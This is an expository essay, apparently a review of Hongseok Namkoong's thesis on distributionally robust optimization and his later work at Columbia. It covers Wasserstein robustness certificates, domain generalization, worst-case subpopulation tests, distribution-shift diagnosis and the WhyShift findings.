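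If $\gamma$ stays at 3, the certificate remains valid at other radii but is no longer exact. At a radius of 0.5, for example, the certificate is 2.25 and the robust risk is 2. For $\gamma\le1$, the search has no finite maximum. At $\gamma=1$, the objective is $z-\tfrac12$, which grows without bound as $z$ increases.

For real data the bound must also hold around the unknown $P_0$. With high probability, simultaneously for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ in the ranges their theorem covers,

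$$\sup_{P:W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i)+\epsilon_n.$$

For a model with a fixed number of parameters, $\epsilon_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, because it is enough for the sample average of $\phi_\gamma$ to be close to its expectation. Requiring the ball around the sample to contain $P_0$ would give a much slower rate, $n^{-1/d}$ for data of dimension $d$.

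For deep networks, however, $\epsilon_n$ can be enormous. Sinha and colleagues say the full bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they omit $\epsilon_n$ when they plot it. Without that term, the bound on simulated data nearly equals the worst-case test loss near the radius reached in training. One can also compute the bound on a set of test examples without $\epsilon_n$, but it then covers only perturbations of those examples. Both versions limit only an average loss, so they don't guarantee a correct prediction on any particular input.

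### Digits and a balancing pole

Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ERM and three existing forms of adversarial training on MNIST. The strongest of these, projected-gradient training, searches for the worst image within a fixed distance of each training image. All five methods reached at least 99 percent accuracy on unaltered test digits. Against small attacks, their method matched or outperformed the others. For the chosen $\gamma$, the search had the required downward curvature at 98 percent of the training images. When they halved $\gamma$ to protect against larger attacks, this condition failed at more than 10 percent of them. Their method did worse than the other adversarial methods against large attacks, especially ones that limit the largest change to any single pixel.

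Their other test was a control problem in which a program moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. During training, the robust version replaced each next state with a worse one nearby. They then changed the physics, doubling or halving the pole's mass and length and multiplying or dividing gravity by five. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, up to 400.

| Environment | Standard training | Robust training |
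|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both versions scored 400 in the three easier environments. The result is encouraging because the robust training did not specify in advance which physical quantities would change. But the task is simple, and the only comparison was with standard training.

### Inventing a harder domain

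A new domain may differ from the training data far more than an adversarial image does. Volpi and colleagues adapt the algorithm to these larger changes, using training data from a single domain. The learned features on which they measure the transport cost are the outputs of the network's last hidden layer:

$$c_\theta\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\tfrac12\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

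where $g(x)$ is the vector of features that the network computes from image $x$.

The procedure also keeps its altered images. It trains the network for a while, alters a batch of images by gradient ascent, adds them to the dataset with their original labels, and repeats this $K$ times. Later rounds can start from images altered in earlier rounds, so small changes can accumulate. After the last round, it trains the network on the full enlarged dataset.

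For large $\gamma$, the method approximately adds a penalty to the loss. This penalty pulls two sets of final-layer weights towards each other: the weights for the correct class, and the average of all the classes' weights, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. It almost vanishes when the model is confident and correct. Ridge regression and similar methods, by contrast, pull all weights towards zero.

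The main experiment trained the network on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested it on digits from four other datasets. The table shows accuracy in percent, with $\gamma=1$.

| Test set | ERM | $K=1$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 28.3 | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| MNIST-M (MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds) | 54.8 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| SYN (computer-generated digits) | 40.6 | 41.8 | 44.1 |
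| USPS (scanned handwritten digits) | 78.9 | 77.8 | 76.8 |

Four rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.2 points on the three unfamiliar collections, though the network still misread two thirds of the house numbers. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points on USPS digits, which look much like MNIST digits. Volpi and colleagues attribute the drop to worst-case training, which doesn't explore domains so close to the source.

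They also ran ADDA, a domain adaptation method that uses unlabelled images from the target collection. ADDA did clearly better than the new method on USPS and slightly better on MNIST-M. The new method, which uses no target images, did better on SYN.

In theory $\gamma$ sets how far the invented domain is from the real one, but changing it had little effect on accuracy. With four rounds, accuracy on SVHN stayed between 30.4 and 34.6 percent as $\gamma$ went from $10^{-6}$ to $10^4$, with no clear trend. I suspect that at small $\gamma$ the limit of 15 ascent steps restricts this distance more than the penalty does.

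The right $\gamma$ isn't known in advance, so Volpi and colleagues also trained seven models with different values of $\gamma$ and, for each test image, used the prediction of the most confident model. On the unfamiliar collections, this ensemble did better than both single models and an equally large ensemble of ERM models, so the gain didn't come only from having more models. It brought no improvement on USPS.

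The second test used simulated street scenes, in which the network had to label every pixel as road, building and so on. The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, in percent. When networks were trained on highway scenes in one of five conditions, such as fog or night, the method did better than ERM in all 50 comparisons on two unseen cities. For training at night, it raised the average score in the New York-like city from 11.7 to 20.5. But when the training scenes came from that city in spring, the method lowered the average score on the highway from 15.8 to 13.5. This test did not include the ensemble, because the ensemble's selection rule doesn't carry over directly to labelling pixels.

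### What the guarantees leave out

Sinha and colleagues' guarantees require a smooth network and a $\gamma$ larger than the curvature of its loss. Outside these conditions, they say, their method is a heuristic like the others. Their computational guarantee also fails for a cost function based on the largest change to any pixel, a standard way to measure attacks, because that function doesn't curve in every direction. Volpi and colleagues give no guarantee for a real new domain.

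The cost also determines which changes the model is trained to handle. A large enough change to every pixel can make an image unreadable even to a person, but the training label stays the same. Learned features are a better measure of content, but they come from a network trained only on the source domain. In the method of Volpi and colleagues, both the loss and the cost depend on an image only through those features. If the network ignores some aspect of the images, nothing in the search objective favors varying it, even if it matters in the new domain.

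Exact Wasserstein training is still infeasible for most deep networks. *3D-Learning* (2026) notes that methods for reducing the problem to a finite one assume convex objectives, which deep learning typically lacks. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), the adversarial relaxation can be overly conservative. Both papers use diffusion models, a type of generative network, to describe the possible distributions. This replaces the hand-chosen transport cost with a model of realistic data, which must be accurate even for kinds of data that nobody has collected.

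### One theory for both distances

The thesis uses reweighting and transport to guard against different dangers, with a separate duality formula for each. Blanchet and colleagues combine them by giving each data point a weight $w$ as well as a position $z$. The weights start at 1 and must still average 1 after the change. The worst case maximizes the average of $w\,\ell(\theta;z)$, subject to a budget for changing positions and weights.

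If changing a weight costs infinitely much, only positions can change, and the result is a Wasserstein ball. If moving a point costs infinitely much and a weight of $w$ costs $f(w)$, the result is an f-divergence ball. When the weights need only average 1 over the whole sample, the dual problem is

$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\left\{\lambda\rho+\eta+\mathbb E_Q\Big[\sup_{z,\,w\ge0}\big\{w(\ell(\theta;z)-\eta)-\lambda\,c\big((z,w),(Z,1)\big)\big\}\Big]\right\}.$$

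Fixing $w=1$ cancels $\eta$ and leaves Blanchet and Murthy's formula. Fixing $z=Z$ turns the inner maximum into $\lambda f^*((\ell-\eta)/\lambda)$, as in the f-divergence formula that Duchi and Namkoong used.

If moving and reweighting points both have finite cost, the worst case can combine them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) gives such a cost. Moving a point from $z_0$ to $z$ and changing its weight from 1 to $w$ costs $w\,c(z,z_0)+f(w)$. This example uses the earlier sample of 1, 2 and 3, with the loss equal to the value, squared distance as the transport cost and $f(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2$. At a radius of 7/48, about 0.146, the worst case moves each point up by 1/4 and gives the points weights of 1/2, 1 and 3/2, or probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The robust risk is 2.58, compared with 2.44 for reweighting alone and 2.38 for movement alone at the same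 radius.

For the thesis, this means one procedure could, in principle, both protect a neglected group and allow for unseen variation within it. The duality holds for any finite sample. For continuous baselines, Blanchet and colleagues prove the duality under additional conditions, such as a bounded range of positions and weights, and conjecture that it fails in general without them. The shared formula also doesn't make the search easy for a deep network.

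The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists several other ways to combine the distances, along with versions of the transport distance designed to withstand outliers, which the reweighting methods handle poorly. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops approximations for problems that use several uncertainty sets at once, which can include both Wasserstein and f-divergence balls.

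Namkoong asks when to use which distance. Someone using the combined cost must instead decide how much movement is as plausible as doubling a point's weight, and the duality theorem holds for any choice.

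## What the thesis led to at Columbia

In June 2018, Namkoong listed six problems for future work: the choice between the two distances, the choice of uncertainty set, shifts over time, connections with causal inference, a principled view of adversarial training, and risk-averse sequential decisions. After the doctorate, Namkoong spent a year as a research scientist at Facebook (now Meta) and joined Columbia Business School in 2020.

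Since then, Namkoong has worked most on the choice of uncertainty sets and on causal inference. This later work uses shifts over time as test cases but doesn't develop a separate theory of them. The work on sequential decisions estimates how well a given policy would do rather than training a risk-averse one. Namkoong's December 2025 curriculum vitae lists nothing on adversarial training after a 2020 revision of the paper with Sinha and Duchi.

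### Worst cases for findings and policies

Studies of a treatment usually report its average effect on the people studied, who may differ from the people who later receive it. In *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*, Jeong and Namkoong (2020) look for the worst average effect among all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the study. They use the CVaR formula for shifts in chosen inputs, replacing the expected loss at each $X$ with the expected treatment effect.

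Suppose the treatment is meant to lower the outcome. If effects follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, the treatment helps on average. But the average over the worst-off 90 percent is about +0.095, so leaving out the tenth who benefit most reverses the conclusion. (Jeong and Namkoong use this example but give the value as 0.184, which doesn't match their formula.)

The main application is the effect of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, on whether someone had recently seen a doctor. In survey data from 2009, the average effect was positive and significant at the 99 percent level, but the worst-case effect was not significant even for subpopulations as large as 80 percent of the sample. Over the following decade, the average effect also became insignificant as groups with larger effects, such as recent immigrants, became a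 smaller share of the population. That is consistent with the worst-case result from 2009, though a loss of significance doesn't prove that the effect disappeared.

A finding from another survey passed the test. People were more likely to say the government spent too much when asked about "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor", and this effect remained significant for subpopulations as small as 20 percent of the population. Both analyses assume that the effect at each $X$ stays the same and that the recorded characteristics account for who received the treatment.

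The second assumption often fails in medicine, where doctors act on information they don't write down. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses records of past decisions to estimate how well a new treatment policy would do. It assumes that unrecorded information can change the odds of choosing one action over another by at most a factor of $\Gamma$.

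If hidden information affects every decision, even a small $\Gamma$ can make the estimate very inaccurate. In their simplest example, a hidden factor influences each action and alone determines the reward, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With $\Gamma=2$ and ten decisions, a reward of 1 is 32 times as common as a reward of 0 among the episodes in which the decision-maker always chose the favoured action. The estimated value of always choosing that action is therefore 0.97, although the true value is 0.5.

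So they allow hidden information to affect only one decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient arrives. To estimate what would have happened to untreated patients under treatment, they reweight the outcomes of treated patients as unfavourably as possible. The largest weight can be at most $\Gamma$ times the smallest, and the weights must average 1. Suppose half of the treated patients have an outcome of −1 and half an outcome of +1. With $\Gamma=2$, the worst weights are 4/3 and 2/3, for an average of −1/3. A naive bound that doubles every bad outcome and halves every good one gives −0.75, because it ignores the requirement that the weights average 1. Duality again makes the problem computable, here by turning it into a regression in which outcomes below the prediction count $\Gamma$ times as much as outcomes above it.

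In a simulation of sepsis treatment, the method could show that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while the naive bound could show this only up to 1.75, well below the value of 5 used to generate the data. The simulation has at most five steps. Beyond about ten steps, too few past episodes resemble what the new policy would do for a reliable estimate, and allowing several confounded decisions makes the optimization nonconvex.

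### Testing a finished model

The thesis papers mostly develop ways to train models to do well in the worst case. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) instead estimate how badly an already trained model does on its worst subpopulation. They chose this narrower task partly because worst-case training takes so much computation. The earlier training procedure for shifts in chosen inputs solves a convex program with $n^2$ variables at every gradient step, and doesn't carry over to deep networks that fit their training data.

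The user chooses attributes $Z$, such as age, race or the region of a photograph, and a minimum group size $\alpha$. The procedure uses one part of the held-out data to fit a model that predicts the loss from $Z$. On the rest, it averages the highest fraction $\alpha$ of predicted losses, then corrects for prediction error by adding the average amount by which actual losses in that group exceed predicted losses. A user who can't settle on $\alpha$ can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and find the smallest group size at which the worst-case loss stays below it.

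Li and colleagues first tried this on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as more complex models even on the 5 percent of patients where performance was worst, which supports using the simpler model. But for all the models, the loss on that group was up to six times the average.

In their other test, the four models sorted satellite images into 62 types of land use. All had similar accuracy on images taken up to 2013.

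| Model | Accuracy to 2013, % | Loss to 2013 | Accuracy 2016–2018, % | Accuracy in Africa 2016–2018, % | Loss in Africa 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 38 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet ERM | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 33 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet IRM | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 31 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 31 | 5.61 |

DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss on the older images, but CLIP WiSE-FT did best on the worst-subpopulation test on the same images and then did best on the later ones. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it comes from only four models and one dataset. CLIP also differs from the other models because it was trained on 400 million pairs of images and text.

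All these methods need a group size or a radius. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn's *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) instead fixes the worst acceptable performance and estimates the smallest shift that would push performance below it. In the earlier sample of 80 losses of 0 and 20 losses of 1, a χ² radius of 0.5 raises the robust risk to 0.6, so a system that can tolerate an average loss of 0.6 can withstand a shift of size 0.5. On two test problems, the designs that this measure ranked as most stable kept performing well under both real and simulated shifts. The smallest such shift is harder to estimate when the tolerance is higher, because it then depends on rare, very high losses.

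### Diagnosing the shift first

Work on why a model's performance has dropped was a larger change of approach. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) separates the part of the drop due to covariate shift, in which only the inputs change, from the part due to Y|X shift, in which the same inputs go with different outcomes.

The difficulty is that one can compare outcomes only for inputs that occur in both places. If a model learned from people under 50, there is no telling what its error on older people would have been in the training population. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared distribution, which gives weight only to inputs found in both populations. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the training and target densities, the shared density is proportional to

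$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in percent:

| Age | Share of training population | Share of target population | Share of shared distribution | Error in training population | Error in target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 75 | 25 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| 25 to 49 | 25 | 25 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 50 and over | 0 | 50 | 0 | unknown | 50 |

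The average error is 15 percent in the training population and 40 percent in the target. The decomposition goes from one to the other in three steps:

1. Keep the training errors but use the shared age mix. The error rises from 15 to 18 percent, because the 25–49 group is harder to predict and now counts for more. Reweighting the training data may help with these 3 points.
2. Keep the shared age mix but switch to the target errors. The error rises to 28 percent. These 10 points are Y|X shift, and call for new data from the target or for additional features.
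3. Switch to the target age mix. The error rises to 40 percent. These 12 points come mainly from people aged 50 and over, so the remedy is to collect and label examples of them.

With many input variables, nobody can fill in such a table, so one trains a classifier to tell which population an input came from. If the two samples are equally large, each training example is weighted by the classifier's probability that it came from the target population, and each target example by the probability that it came from the training population. Inputs that clearly belong to one population then get little weight.

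In a later talk, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, Namkoong applied the method to models that predict employment. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, the method attributed the drop in performance mainly to new kinds of inputs. When the data included older people but overrepresented the young, much of the drop came from the different age mix, which reweighting can address. For a model trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, the problem was Y|X shift, because the model did not include education as an input.

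The diagnosis requires outcomes from the target population, so it can't be done before deployment. DRO remains an option then because it doesn't need those outcomes.

### What WhyShift found

Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong built WhyShift, a testbed of five tabular datasets, to find out which shifts are common (*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, 2023). They compared 60,000 model configurations on it. Performance dropped significantly between 169 pairs of training and target populations. Namkoong reports in the talk that Y|X shift was the main cause in 80 percent of them.

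The same project examined 10,000 DRO models, varying the type of distance, the radius, the kind of model and the validation method used to choose settings. The kind of model mattered most, with tree-based models well ahead, and the validation method also mattered a lot. Changing the uncertainty set helped on only some prediction tasks. DRO was unreliable even when the goal was good performance in the US state where the model does worst, which is the kind of goal DRO is designed for.

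One reason is that the worst-case distribution did not resemble any real target. The researchers trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution for a DRO model trained on Californian data. This improved performance in the worst of 50 target states but sharply reduced overall performance across them. Namkoong concludes that researchers had chosen uncertainty sets largely for mathematical convenience and should instead build them from observed shifts. An early attempt at this, for a model trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana, allowed shifts only in the outcome and a few selected inputs. Results varied a lot with the choice of inputs, so knowing the general type of shift is not enough.

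WhyShift exposes a weakness in methods that guard only against covariate shift. The worst-case treatment effect and the mixture covariate shift method both assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. A model could do well on every large subpopulation of one state and still fail in another where that relation differs. More robust training may not solve this. A 2023 NeurIPS tutorial argued that when the relation changes, which is called Y|X shift, one shouldn't expect a single model to do well everywhere. If the same input usually goes with a high income in one place and a low income in another, any fixed prediction will usually be wrong in one of them.

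The findings are consistent with the theorems in the thesis, which bound the loss only for shifts inside the uncertainty set. The 80 percent figure comes from tabular data, much of it from the US census, and covers only cases where performance had dropped significantly. It may not apply to photographs, where the right label rarely depends on where the picture was taken. Namkoong still considers DRO useful when one can describe the likely shifts succinctly, as with fairness across demographic groups.

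Whether a change counts as Y|X shift also depends on which features the data include. A model trained on Californian data without language information did poorly in Puerto Rico, where the official languages are different. Adding language to the training data improved its performance there. Part of what had looked like a change in how outcomes depend on inputs was therefore a change in language, which the original data had left out.

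### A library, a course and another route to robustness

Namkoong still works on DRO. In 2025 Liu, Wang, Lam, Namkoong and Blanchet released a Python library for applying it in machine learning. A shared implementation makes it easier to run the kind of comparison across models and uncertainty sets that WhyShift called for.

The thesis also shaped Reliable Statistical Learning, a doctoral course Namkoong taught at Columbia in 2020, 2023 and 2025. Namkoong's *B9145*, the 2020 course description, opens with almost the same list of dangers as the thesis abstract: noisy inputs, changes in environment, omitted variables and adversarial attacks. Namkoong's *Lecture 4* (2020) is on distributional robustness. Columbia Business School's faculty page now lists the course under the broader title Topics in Trustworthy AI.

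Meanwhile, Namkoong worked on robustness without a worst-case objective. CLIP can classify images using verbal descriptions of the categories, without further training. Fine-tuning it on a particular task improves accuracy on that task but can make it less robust to other kinds of images. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, including Namkoong, average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. The best model in the satellite test used this method, called WiSE-FT. A related paper from the same year, *Model soups*, averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks.

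Neither method specifies an uncertainty set or searches for a worst-case distribution. In the later talk, Namkoong concluded that in image recognition only larger training datasets had made models robust, and changes to the training algorithm had not. Since data are expensive, this makes it more important to know which data to collect, and the decomposition is meant to guide that choice.

### Work with other roots

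Much of Namkoong's research at Columbia did not grow out of the thesis. Namkoong says the year at Facebook led to the work on adaptive experiments, which change how they assign participants as results arrive. The standard algorithms have good theoretical guarantees, but companies rarely use them because they are hard to implement and often perform poorly. Namkoong and colleagues design algorithms for experiments with only a few large batches, using optimization and simulation instead of long-run guarantees. The motive is similar to that of the later criticism of DRO, but the methods are different.

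Namkoong and Ye's research on uncertainty draws on yet another source, the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who treated uncertainty about a hidden quantity as uncertainty about observations one hasn't seen. A sequence model, which predicts each item from those before it, can generate many versions of the missing observations, and the variation among them indicates how uncertain the model is. In December 2024 Namkoong described this as the research group's approach to making AI safer and more capable. Other recent papers are about queues, simulated personas, the mix of data for training language models, and synthetic tools for developing AI agents.

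In December 2025, Namkoong, then an assistant professor at Columbia, listed 21 papers as under review or in preparation. Four are directly about distributional robustness: the paper on treatment effects, WhyShift, the worst-subpopulation test and the Python library. Some newer work connects the two periods. A 2024 report with Zeng, Liu and Lam uses language-model embeddings (numerical representations of text) to help models adapt to Y|X shift in tabular data. Another project, with Mittal, Ma and Joshi, is about choosing which examples to label when testing a model on unfamiliar data.
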